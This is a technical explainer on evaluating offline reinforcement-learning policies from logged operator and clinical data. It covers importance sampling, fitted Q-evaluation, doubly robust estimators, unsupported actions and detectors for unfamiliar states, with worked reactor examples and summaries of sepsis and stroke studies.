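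## Estimating the policy's value from the logs

An agreement score counts disagreements but doesn't measure their effect on outcomes. Off-policy evaluation tries to measure that effect by estimating the policy's value, the average return it would earn if it made the decisions itself. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) sorts most estimators into three families: some reweight the logged outcomes, some predict outcomes with a fitted model, and some do both.

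### Reweighting the operators' outcomes

Suppose for now that each run is a single decision. Let $d(s)$ be the probability of state $s$, and $q(s,a)$ the expected return of action $a$ there. Multiplying and dividing by the behaviour policy gives

$$V(\pi) = \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,q(s,a) = \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\,q(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over what the operators did, with each return multiplied by its importance weight $w = \pi/\beta$. Importance sampling replaces this average with one over the $n$ logged records:

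$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i r_i$$

One policy always opens the valve to 50% in the hot state. The operators did so with probability 0.4, so the 40 matching records each get a weight of 2.5 and the other 60 get zero. The estimate is 40 × 2.5 × 10 / 100 = 10, which is the policy's true value.

The derivation needs $\beta$ to be above zero wherever $\pi$ is. It also needs the correct $\beta$, and no hidden confounding.

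Plain importance sampling can return impossible values. If the true probability is 0.4 but the operators happened to choose 50% in 50 of the 100 records, the estimate is 12.5, more than any logged action earned. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Now the estimate is 10 again. The weighted form is slightly biased in small samples, but Lai, Zou and Song (2020) note in *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* that its squared bias shrinks as $1/n^2$ and its variance only as $1/n$, so the bias soon becomes negligible. For single decisions, the estimate is an average of logged returns, so it can't fall below the lowest of them, which is 7 in the hot state, whatever the policy does.

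The effective sample size shows how much of the log is left after weighting:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the 50% policy it is 100² / 250 = 40, the number of matching records.

### What is left after twenty steps

In a run of many decisions, the weight of the reward at step $t$ is the product of the ratios up to that step:

$$\rho_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\beta(a_k \mid s_k)}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\gamma^t \rho_{i,t}\, r_{i,t}$$

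For a deterministic policy, a single mismatch makes the product zero for the rest of the run. If the policy matches the operators at 80% of steps, independently at each step, it matches 33% of runs after five steps, 11% after ten, and about 1.2% ($0.8^{20}$) after 20. In a log of 100 runs of 20 steps, there is a 31% chance that no run matches to the end. Any run that does has a weight of about 87.

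Mismatches between a policy and a mixed log are rarely independent. If the policy copies one operator who handled 80% of the runs, it matches those runs throughout. An evaluator should count matching runs directly, because an 80% agreement score could also come from mismatches scattered across all the runs.

Estimates of early rewards draw on more of the log than estimates of late ones, which helps when later rewards are heavily discounted. It doesn't help when the only reward arrives at the end, such as survival to discharge.

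The other way to keep data is to limit how far the policy departs from the operators, as Matsson and colleagues do. If a policy copies the operators at 19 of 20 steps and at the remaining step takes an action they chose 40% of the time, 40% of the runs can still be used in the estimate.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) give an example of such restraint in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. They used 29,765 hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 to train a policy for giving drugs that remove excess fluid, and grouped patients into 60 states. The policy defers to clinicians in 36 states, recommends what most clinicians already do in 22, and clearly departs from practice in only 2. By weighted importance sampling on 6,805 stays from 2019, estimated mortality among patients who reached those two states was 2.2% under the policy, against 3.8%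 under the clinicians (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points). The log can support a claim this narrow, but it covers only one hospital, and a clinician who departed from the usual choice in those two states may have had a reason that the records omit.

### Predicting the outcomes with a model

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does without importance weights. Starting from any value function $Q_0$, it repeats a regression on the logged records:

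$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_Q \sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in\mathcal{D}} \Big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')\Big)^2$$

The estimate is the final value function averaged over the starting states and the policy's first actions. The method uses every record, including those where the operator's action differed from the policy's, and needs no estimate of $\beta$. Mandyam and colleagues chose a simpler model-based estimator for single decisions because they would have had to infer the clinicians' action probabilities from limited data.

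FQE requires the log to cover the states and actions that the policy would produce. It also requires realizability, meaning the chosen type of model can represent the policy's true values. If it can't, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve, adding more records won't fix the problem.

Since the policy is fixed, FQE avoids the overestimation that comes from maximising over actions. But training may already have steered the policy towards actions whose values the critic overestimated, and FQE will overestimate them too if its model extrapolates like the critic.

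The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision it is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

If a poor model predicts 8 for every opening, the prediction alone gives the 50% policy a value of 8. The model predicts 2 too little for each of the 40 matching records, and each record has a weight of 2.5, so the correction is 40 × 2.5 × 2 / 100 = 2 and the total is the correct 10. If instead the model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors are zero, so the correction is zero whatever the weights are, and the total is again 10.

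One correct part is enough, which explains the name, but two wrong parts are not. With the poor model and the mistaken weight of 6.7 from the earlier discussion of operators' shares, the estimate is 13.3. For runs of several steps, Lai and colleagues give the form

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_t \gamma^t\Big[\rho_{i,t-1}\hat V(s_{i,t}) + \rho_{i,t}\big(r_{i,t} - \hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big]$$

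where $\rho_{i,-1} = 1$. The products of ratios are back, so long runs make the correction noisy even when the model is good.

### Several loggers

With a mixed log, the evaluator has to decide whose probability goes in the denominator of the importance weight. Using the probability from the operator who made the decision can be a bad choice, even though it is the obvious one.

*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a small example. There are two equally likely situations, and in each a good action earns 10 and a bad one earns 1. The policy under evaluation picks the good action with probability 0.8, so its value is 8.2. One logger picks the good action with probability 0.2 and the other with 0.9, and each contributes a single record.

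A good action by the dissimilar logger has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so its reward counts as 40. A bad action's reward counts as 0.25. An estimate from one of this logger's records therefore has a variance of 252.8. For the similar logger, the two values are 8.9 and 2, and the variance is 4.27. Averaging one record from each logger gives a variance of (252.8 + 4.27)/4 = 64.27, so discarding the dissimilar logger's record makes the estimate much more precise.

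| Estimator | Variance |
|---|---|
| Both records, each weighted by its own logger | 64.27 |
| The similar logger's record only | 4.27 |
| Both records, weighted by the average of the loggers (balanced) | 12.43 |
| Separate estimates, combined by inverse variance | 4.20 |

Agarwal and colleagues report the first two values in the table, and the others follow from their numbers. They prove that, when every logger has support for the policy, the balanced estimator never has a higher variance than weighting each record by its own logger. The table shows that it can still do worse than dropping one logger's records. In the last row, the dissimilar logger gets under 2% of the total weight.

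The balanced estimator needs support only from the loggers combined, which matters more for operator logs than the variance does. Operator A never opened the hot valve to 50%. If the evaluator weights B's 40 matching records by B's own probability of 0.5, each gets a weight of 2, and the hot-state estimate for the 50% policy is 8 instead of 10. More data would not remove this error. Combining the operators' estimates by inverse variance would be worse. A's records all have a weight of zero, so A's estimate and its apparent variance are both 0, and the formula counts only A's estimate.

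These results also assume that every logger encountered the same mix of states, but A and B did not. Averaging A and B by their overall shares, the mistake described earlier, would give 26.7 for the 50% policy in the hot state.

Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, settled which estimator is best in theory. It is the doubly robust one, with the pooled behaviour policy in the weights and a correct model of the rewards. Its variance is

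$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w^2\sigma^2(s,a)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big[v(s)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2(s,a)$ is the noise in the reward and $v(s)$ is the policy's value in state $s$. The first term is the noise magnified by the squared weights, and the second is the variation between states. Both are zero in the example of Agarwal and colleagues, because the rewards have no noise and the policy earns 8.2 in either situation. With a correct model, one record would give the exact answer. Kallus and colleagues also found that knowing which logger produced a record does not lower this minimum. In an operator log the names still matter, because the evaluator needs them to estimate the pooled probabilities in the first place.

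Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, do not use the reward model. Their estimator adds a correction, built from the loggers' probabilities, that averages to zero and cancels part of the noise. With known probabilities and enough data, it is at least as precise as each of the three weighting schemes in the table. In a synthetic test with a million records, its relative error was about 0.0002, compared with 0.0005 for the inverse-variance combination. For their other tests, they turned four classification datasets into decision problems, with two artificial loggers that mix the same two policies in different proportions.

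Human operators don't record how likely they were to choose each action. Agarwal and colleagues can assume these probabilities are known because their loggers are programs whose code a company can store. Kallus and colleagues extend their estimator to unknown probabilities, with guarantees under further conditions. Huh and Seo say that their estimator still converges to the correct value if the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones, but errors in those probabilities directly affect its precision, so it is generally no longer guaranteed to be optimal. In a plant or a hospital ward, the choice between these estimators probably matters less than how well the behaviour model estimates the operators' action probabilities.

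Most of this theory covers single decisions. For whole runs, Lai and colleagues weight each run by its own operator's probabilities, then combine the operators' estimates by inverse variance. This avoids the error, described earlier, of multiplying pooled probabilities over many steps, but it requires every operator to have some chance of doing anything the policy does. In a simulated recommendation system with five behaviour policies, the simplest version of this method reduced the error of both plain and weighted importance sampling. With only one behaviour policy, it increased the error because half the data was used to estimate the variances.

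### The shut valve gets a good score

A policy that copies the operators in all ordinary states but shuts the valve whenever the reactor is hot would earn 10 in 99% of decisions and −100 in the rest, for an average of 8.9. The operators earned 9.99 per decision.

| Estimator | Value of the policy |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 9.90 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 10.00 |
| FQE with the straight-line critic | 10.05 |
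| Doubly robust with the same critic | 10.05 |
| Truth | 8.90 |

All four are at least a full point too high, and three of them rate the policy above the operators.

Weighted importance sampling gives the 9,900 ordinary records a weight of 1 and the 100 hot ones a weight of 0, so it averages only 10s and its estimate is 10. FQE uses the line's prediction of 15 for the 1% of decisions where the valve is shut, so its estimate is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 15 = 10.05. The doubly robust estimator cannot correct that prediction because the logs contain no record of a shut valve.

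Plain importance sampling puts the policy below the operators, but only by accident, because it treats missing outcomes as returns of zero. Subtracting 20 from every return would make them all negative and reverse the order, with the operators at −10.01 and the policy at −9.90, even though nothing about the reactor had changed.

The usual measures of confidence don't reveal this error. The effective sample size is 9,900 out of 10,000. Every resample of the log gives a weighted estimate of 10.00, so the confidence interval has zero width and misses the true value. The lower confidence limit, which some release tests rely on, is also 10.00.

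One trace remains. The average weight should be 1, and here it is 0.99. For single decisions,

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[w] = \sum_s d(s)\sum_{a:\,\beta(a \mid s)>0}\pi(a \mid s) = 1 - \Pr(\text{the policy's action is outside the support})$$

The shortfall of 0.01 is therefore the share of decisions for which the log contains no evidence. Its standard error is about 0.001, so it is easy to detect. But weighted importance sampling divides by the average weight, so the shortfall is visible only if someone reports it separately.

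A shortfall in the average weight below 1 is also harder to detect in longer runs. With 1,000 runs of 20 steps and a policy that matches the operators at 80% of steps, the standard error of the average is about 0.3, which would hide a shortfall of 0.01 or even 0.2. Evaluators should therefore break the average down by region and by step. In the valve example, the average in the hot state is exactly 0, so the shortfall there is obvious.

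Once the gap is visible, the evaluator can bound its effect. The log determines 9.9 of the policy's value, and the unsupported 1% adds between 0.01 times the worst possible return and 0.01 times the best. If the plant's engineers say that returns lie between −100 and 10, the value is between 8.9 and 10. This range includes the true value but doesn't show whether the policy is better than the operators. Its lower end depends on the −100, which comes from the engineers rather than the log.

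Earlier work filled such gaps by asking clinicians to judge what an untried treatment would have done. Mandyam and colleagues instead asked language models to predict a patient's potassium or sodium level after a different dose, then converted the prediction into a reward. In most cases these predicted outcomes improved the estimates, especially when the policy's doses differed greatly from the logged ones, though adding more of them eventually stopped helping. However, the predictions were checked against doses that patients had received, so the models' accuracy on other doses is inferred. For the valve, one engineer's annotation that shutting it returns about −100 would correct the estimate to 8.9.

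An average may be the wrong target. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that decisions about individuals require the distribution of outcomes and not just its mean. The same estimators can estimate the probability of a runaway if the evaluator replaces the return with an indicator that equals 1 when the reactor runs away and 0 otherwise. But no logged run contains a runaway, so every reweighted estimate of that probability is zero, although the true figure for this policy is 1% of decisions.

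### A gain that disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows that an estimate can mislead even when the log contains every kind of treatment, unlike the log in the valve example. The study used a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 specialist hospitals and analysed the 44,894 admitted after guidelines changed in 2018. The policies chose among six drug combinations to prevent further clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward came mainly from disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead).

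Importance sampling failed immediately. Doctors gave one combination to 58.9% of patients and another to only 1.7%, and the effective sample size was 0.21%, or about 94 of the 44,894 patients. Rhee's threshold for using the method is 10%.

The policies' own critics could not replace FQE. Over about 450 training runs, their value estimates were 5 to 131 times those of FQE. Part of that ratio may come from dividing by FQE gains close to zero, and Rhee warns that the ratio depends on the dataset and the algorithm. But even a fivefold difference is enough to rule out using a critic's estimate as evidence for its own policy.

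That left FQE, which Rhee calls the least problematic choice. With a typical reward, the learned policy's estimated value was 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.048). With an added penalty for early worsening, the gain was 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The result also passed a sensitivity test for hidden confounding by a wide margin, but that test deserves little weight. Rhee's conversion divides the gain by its standard error, so a more precise estimate of the same gain passes more easily.

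Rhee suspected that the bias came from the reward. Disability after three months depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival, and sicker patients received different treatment. A value function that accounts for severity imperfectly may attribute the effects of severity to the treatment. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict each outcome from information recorded before treatment, and used the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes as the reward. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in disability.

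| Reward | Patients | Estimated gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, three months | 44,894 | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With penalty for early worsening | 44,894 | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Prognosis removed from final outcome | 44,894 | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Prognosis removed from outcome and penalty | 44,894 | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One year | 35,744 | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One year, prognosis removed | 35,744 | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

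The 600 patients from the earlier example show how the subtraction works. Suppose their severity was recorded after all, but the value function ignores it. Treated patients then survive less often than untreated ones, 72% against 77%. Average survival is 91.7% for mild cases and 56.7% for severe ones, so a forecast based on severity predicts 205 survivors among the treated and 240 among the untreated. The actual numbers were 215 and 230. Measured against the forecast, treatment is 6.7 percentage points better instead of 5 points worse. The true benefit is 7.5 points, so the subtraction removed the bias and a little of the real effect. Rhee puts that loss at no more than 27% in the stroke data.

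Subtracting the prognosis would not have changed a correct estimate of the gain. No policy can alter a patient's condition on arrival, so the prognosis is the same under the learned policy and under the doctors, and it cancels in the difference between their values. If the estimated gain changes, at least one of the estimates is wrong. This makes the subtraction an easy test wherever the starting state strongly predicts the outcome, including reactor start-ups that begin in different conditions.

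The three-month comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adjustment, because in Rhee's formulas the adjusted reward also drops a separate penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The policies seem to differ too, since Rhee reports different effective sample sizes for them. The one-year rewards give a better comparison. When the reward subtracts each patient's predicted outcome instead of the average outcome of all patients, the gain still falls from 0.0133 to nothing.

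The p-values are also somewhat too small, because the 15 evaluations behind each one reuse the same patients. The gains hardly matter clinically. Even the best three-month gain was about 6% of the smallest meaningful difference in disability, which is one point on the scale, or 0.167 in units of reward.

The study covers one national registry of specialist hospitals that follow guidelines closely, which leaves little for a policy to improve. About 98% of the recorded features did not change between the two decisions, so the study provides little evidence about long sequences. Rhee, the only author, works for the company JLK Inc. and cannot release the patient records. Rhee also concedes that the FQE model may be unable to represent the true values. Two separate analyses that did not use reinforcement learning gave results in the same direction, and one of them found no significant reduction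 in further strokes.

### How the estimators compare

Developers often need only to know which of several policies is best, and the evidence favours FQE for this. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tang and Wiens tested four popular estimators, with healthcare in mind, as substitutes for the validation score that offline learning lacks. By Rhee's account of their results, FQE's ranking of policies correlated at 0.89 with the true ranking, while the correlation for rankings by the policies' own critics stayed below 0.3. Tang and Wiens also cite earlier work in which FQE selected good settings on several control tasks, and a 2021 benchmark of continuous control in which no other estimator ranked policies better.

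These comparisons still shape practice, but they establish less than a score of 0.89 suggests. Researchers need a simulator to know the true ranking, and simulated data normally contain no hidden confounding and come from a behaviour policy that the researchers programmed. A good ranking also doesn't show that the estimated values are accurate. An estimator that adds 2 to every learned policy's value ranks those policies perfectly, but it would put the valve policy at 10.9 instead of 8.9, above the 9.99 that the operators earned.

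Recent clinical studies have not settled on one method. Lee and colleagues mainly use weighted importance sampling because it makes relatively few assumptions, and they check the results with a weighted doubly robust estimator, a fitted model of the patients, and FQE. Rhee relies on FQE because the importance weights collapsed. These choices are compatible because Lee's diuretic policy stays close to clinical practice, while Rhee's stroke data had too few usable records for weighting.

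A mixed log lets the evaluator test an estimator without a simulator. The evaluator hides one operator's runs, clones that operator's policy, estimates its value from everyone else's runs and compares the estimate with the average return in the hidden runs. Mandyam and colleagues did something similar with groups of patients, for example estimating the value of high-dose treatment from patients on low doses. The two groups should have similar starting states, or a difference in cases will look like an error in the estimator. The test covers only actions that some operator took, so an estimator can pass it and still misjudge a policy that shuts a valve no operator ever shut.

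### A procedure for the evaluator

The order of the steps matters because later ones are pointless if an earlier one fails. The evaluator first computes the average weight in each region and lists any actions that have no records in the log. The effective sample size, counted in runs, then largely determines which method to use.

| Situation | Main estimate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs, policy close to practice, many matching runs | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
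| Moderate runs, calibrated behaviour model | Doubly robust | Its two parts, reported separately |
| Long runs or few matches, policy's actions well covered | FQE with several types of model | Weighted importance sampling over the first few steps |
| Policy takes actions that the log lacks | A range, using limits set by plant or clinical staff | Simulator or supervised trial |

Rhee's 10% threshold is a reasonable warning sign, but meeting it doesn't guarantee much. With 100 start-ups, the threshold is only ten start-ups, and the policy that shuts the valve passes with a score of 99%.

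Next to the estimate, the evaluator should publish:

- the effective sample size in runs, and the share of the total weight held by the largest few;
- the average weight by region and step, with its standard error;
- the operators' observed return, and what the estimator gives for an operator whose runs were hidden from it;
- FQE results from at least two types of model that extrapolate differently (for the valve, the line gives 10.05 and the curve 8.90);
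- the estimated gain before and after subtracting the outcome predicted from the starting state.

The same list can include the value from the policy's own critic, clearly labelled. Rhee advises against interpreting the critic's value alone when it is more than twice the FQE estimate.

Sometimes the evaluator should not report a single number. This is true when the policy takes unsupported actions where a mistake could be severe and no one can put a limit on the damage. It is also true when the claimed gain is smaller than the disagreement between models that fit the log equally well, when it is smaller than the error on the hidden operator, or when it disappears after the evaluator subtracts prognosis. Parbhoo and colleagues point out more generally that no amount of observational data can identify some values, and that the remedy is an experiment or a further assumption that someone has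 to defend. For the valve policy, the evaluator should report that 1% of decisions have no supporting evidence, that all of them are on a hot reactor, and that the value lies between 8.9 and 10 if the engineers' limits are right.

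## Searching for unsafe choices where the logs are silent

An evaluator can't determine whether the valve policy's unsupported decisions are dangerous by analysing the same records further. The evaluator has to list these decisions, work out which could do the most harm, and use knowledge from outside the log, such as physics, clinical guidelines and staff judgement.

### Listing the unfamiliar actions

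The evaluator runs the policy on every logged state, without carrying out its actions, and lists the actions that fall outside the support. Counting is enough if states and actions come in a few categories. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) did this for their reconstruction of the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. The reconstruction sorts intensive-care patients into 750 states, and doses of fluid and vasopressors into 25 combinations. In 15 states, the reconstructed policy recommended a treatment that clinicians had chosen at most 1% of the time.

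A minimum count is a weak safeguard. The original code discards any action with fewer than five records in a state, but it kept one rare recommendation that had six records out of 632. All six patients lived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the most common treatment in that state. If the rare treatment had the same 92% survival rate, all six patients would still survive 60% of the time.

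Continuous measurements need a score for unfamiliarity and a cut-off. Each type of detector has its own weakness:

| Detector | Score | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Share of the logged actions in that state | An action with a few lucky records |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the closest logged state-action pairs | One abnormal value among many normal ones |
| Density model | Estimated probability density of the pair | An action midway between two operators' habits |
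| Ensemble | Disagreement between separately trained models | An action on which every model makes the same mistake |

Ensembles also confuse ignorance with noise. If a process is very random, all the models make vague predictions, even where the log has plenty of records. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate the two by training $K$ models that each predict a distribution $f_k$ for the next state, and computing

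$$u(s,a) = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(f_k)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. When all the models make the same vague prediction, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. When each model makes a precise prediction but the predictions differ, $u$ is large. When all of them make the same precise and wrong prediction, $u$ is zero again, and no cut-off will catch the error. Far from the data this can easily happen, as with the straight lines that all give the shut valve a value of 15.

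### What a calibrated cut-off guarantees

Seo and colleagues set their cut-off by conformal prediction, which uses scores on held-out data to guarantee an error rate. Because steps within a run are not independent, they give each held-out run a single score, a high quantile of its step scores. With $N$ runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$-th smallest score. For 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 95th smallest, and a new run from the same source has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. The guarantee doesn't cover runs by a new operator, because they don't come from the same source.

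The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not misses on unfamiliar data. A detector that scored actions at random could also have a 5% false-alarm rate, and it would miss 95% of the shut valves.

Seo and colleagues could measure misses because they used a simulated car whose safe region they could calculate exactly. The log held 1,000 safe drives, none of which entered the forbidden strips at the edges of the map. They built a safety monitor on each detector, with every cut-off calibrated on the same held-out data, and then shifted the cut-off of their own detector:

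| Detector behind the monitor | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the state alone | 99% | 56% |
| Density of the state and action | 98% | 87% |
| Spread of the ensemble's predictions | 88% | 97% |
| Ensemble disagreement $u$ | 93% | 95% |
| The same, cut-off raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
| The same, cut-off lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |

When the search considered the state without the action, it missed almost half of the unsafe states. A modest change in the cut-off worsened the results even more, and an evaluator at a plant would not have noticed because nobody there knows the true safe region.

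A practical substitute is to create gaps in the logs on purpose. The evaluator can remove operator B's 40 hot-state records of a 50% opening, refit the detector, and check whether it now flags that opening. The evaluator can also insert a shut valve into logged hot states. These tests measure the detector's miss rate, but only for gaps like the ones the evaluator thought to create.

### Ranking the list by harm

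An action missing from the log may be harmless, and an action that fills the log may be dangerous:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the log | Opening the hot valve to 50% | A habit that slowly damages the equipment |
| Absent from the log | Opening it to 55% | Shutting it |

A detector can identify actions that the logs don't cover, but the release decision depends on whether the policy's actions are safe. Rejecting every unfamiliar action would also rule out harmless ones, like those of the reactor controllers that often acted outside the range of the logged data without failing.

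Sorting the list by the severity of the worst plausible outcome, and by frequency only among cases of similar severity, is safer than sorting by frequency alone, which would rank rare but severe cases too low. Suppose the policy chooses an unfamiliar valve opening in 2,000 ordinary decisions, where the worst plausible loss is 1, and shuts the valve in 100 hot ones, where the loss is 110. The hot decisions account for 11,000 of the 13,000 points at stake, but sorting by frequency would put them below the ordinary ones. Frequencies in the log may also differ from those the policy will encounter, because a policy that cools less will produce more hot reactors.

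The severity estimates have to come from engineers or clinicians, not from the critic, because the critic may be the reason the policy chose the action.

Experts then review the cases at the top of the list. Each reviewer sees the recorded state, the preceding hours and two unlabelled actions in random order, one from the operator and one from the policy. The reviewer rates both actions and writes down the worst likely result of each before learning which is which. Hiding the labels prevents general trust or distrust of computers from affecting the ratings. The real outcome is also hidden, because knowing that a patient died makes the treatment look worse.

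The evaluator should also show reviewers some cases where the policy's action is familiar, and a few actions known to be dangerous. Objections to 30% of the policy's actions are weak evidence that it is unsafe if reviewers also object to 30% of the operators' actions. If reviewers approve a dangerous action planted as a test, such as shutting a valve, their approval of other actions is weak evidence that those are safe. Blinding reviewers to the source of each action won't always work, since an experienced nurse may recognise a strange dose as the computer's.

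If one reviewer describes a plausible way for an action to wreck the reactor, that is a reason to investigate even if four others approved the action, so the result should not be settled by vote. The evaluator chose these cases for their potential harm, so estimating how often the policy fails requires a separate random sample rather than the share of bad cases found here.

### Inspecting whole trajectories

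A dose that looks odd alone may make sense as part of a plan, so reviewers sometimes need to see a prediction of what happens next. In trajectory inspection, Ji and colleagues use a model learned from the log to simulate a real patient's course under the policy, then compare it with the patient's hospital record, including the doctors' notes. They pick patients for whom the policy recommends a rare and much more aggressive treatment, or for whom the model predicts a far better outcome than the patient had.

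The first rule flagged a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery, in the state with the six lucky records. For patients in that state, clinicians most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressors, a choice they made about a quarter of the time. The policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial vasopressor dose. Her scans had already shown signs of fluid in the lungs, and the extra fluid could have made this worse.

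In two of the five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of that dose. Her simulated blood pressure barely responded to the vasopressor, although her real blood pressure had risen soon after an earlier dose.

The second rule flagged a man who had collapsed because of a large lung tumour. In reality he died, but he survived in all five simulations, in which the policy gave him only limited fluids and vasopressors. The recorded state contained no information about the cancer.

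Ji and colleagues acknowledge that two patients are weak evidence, so they looked for the same faults across the dataset. They examined the 100 states where clinicians had most rarely chosen the action the policy recommended. These states account for 26.2% of the training records, and clinicians had chosen the recommended action in them 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state. The clinicians' most common treatment included no vasopressors in 99 of the 100 states, but the policy recommended them in 87, often in large doses.

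The impossible discharges were also common in the simulations. Of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% had the patient on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9% of the real ones.

Ji and colleagues trace part of this to how the researchers prepared the data. Each record covers four hours and stores the highest dose in that time, so a patient who came off vasopressors early in the interval still appears to be on them at the end. The researchers also cut every stay off after 20 records and attached the patient's eventual outcome to the last one. The model therefore learns that a stay can end suddenly even when a patient is critically ill, and the policy exploits those endings.

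None of this required knowing the policy's true value. But the review was not blind, because the researchers knew the patients' outcomes and which course came from the model. This matters more for fine judgements about dose than for a discharge on vasopressors, which is implausible whoever proposed it.

### Changing an input when the right response is known

Experts sometimes know how a policy's action should change with its inputs, even when nobody knows the best action. For example, a reactor controller should not reduce cooling when the temperature rises and nothing else improves, and it should not move the coolant valve when only the operator's name changes. The evaluator can write down such rules before seeing the policy, then change the inputs and check whether the policy's actions follow them. A policy that closes the valve when the temperature input rises fails this test, even if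 the logs don't show what happens when the valve is closed on a hot reactor.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) applies this idea to two sepsis policies trained on the same hospital records. MedDT imitates clinicians' doses of fluid and vasopressors, and its inputs include the previous doses. HCT-RL takes only the patient's measurements as input and is trained with a conservative critic as well as imitation.

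The first of three tests added noise to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and measured how much the doses changed. The second replaced each patient's lactate with 15 levels in turn, from two standard deviations below the mean to five above, and held each level for the whole 24-hour window. High lactate is a sign that organs are short of oxygen, and guidelines use it to direct treatment. The third test lowered blood pressure, either alone or while also worsening heart rate and lactate, and checked whether the vasopressor dose rose faster when all three worsened.

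| Measure | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error against clinicians' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Estimated value by FQE | 65.29 ± 1.10 | 63.43 ± 0.84 |
| Change in dose from creatinine noise | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Rank correlation of treatment with lactate | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Extra vasopressor response when everything worsens | About zero | Positive |

MedDT looks better on the two standard measures, although the FQE ranges just overlap. But as lactate rose, its average treatment fell by about 15% before partly recovering at extreme lactate levels. HCT-RL's treatment rose steadily, by about 10% in total. On newer records from the same hospital, MedDT gave less vasopressor when heart rate and lactate worsened along with blood pressure than when blood pressure fell alone.

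Ren and Liao attribute this to what they call toxic mimicry, in which a model copies the withdrawal of care. When doctors and families decide to stop aggressive treatment and keep a dying patient comfortable, staff reduce the vasopressors. These patients often have high lactate, and the records don't mark the decision, so a model trained to imitate the recorded treatment could learn that very high lactate calls for less treatment.

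The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The two policies differ in their inputs, training signal and use of a critic. HCT-RL's imitation loss also weights errors 21 times as heavily when the clinician gave an active dose, which might be enough to make the policy treat more. Any of these differences could have produced the result.

The lactate test also combines the fluid and vasopressor doses into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, so it doesn't measure vasopressors separately. If fluid falls from 3 units to 1 while vasopressor rises from 4 to 4.5, the combined number drops from 5 to 4.6. Guidelines tie vasopressors mainly to blood pressure, which the test held fixed, so it isn't obvious that the vasopressor dose should have risen.

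Changing lactate alone also creates patients who may not exist. If a real patient's lactate stayed five standard deviations above the mean for a day, other measurements would usually change too. MedDT's input also includes the doses that the real patient received, which don't fit the invented illness. The drop in the doses MedDT chooses could be extrapolation error on these inputs. Ren and Liao acknowledge that their method changes biomarkers independently. The blood-pressure test is more realistic because it changes three measurements together.

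The lactate and blood-pressure results come from a single trained copy of each policy, the one with the lowest validation error among five random seeds. The correlation of +1.00 means only that 15 averages from one model were in increasing order. The creatinine result covers all five seeds, but a clinician might have good reason to change fluids when kidney function changes, so some sensitivity to creatinine is not necessarily a fault.

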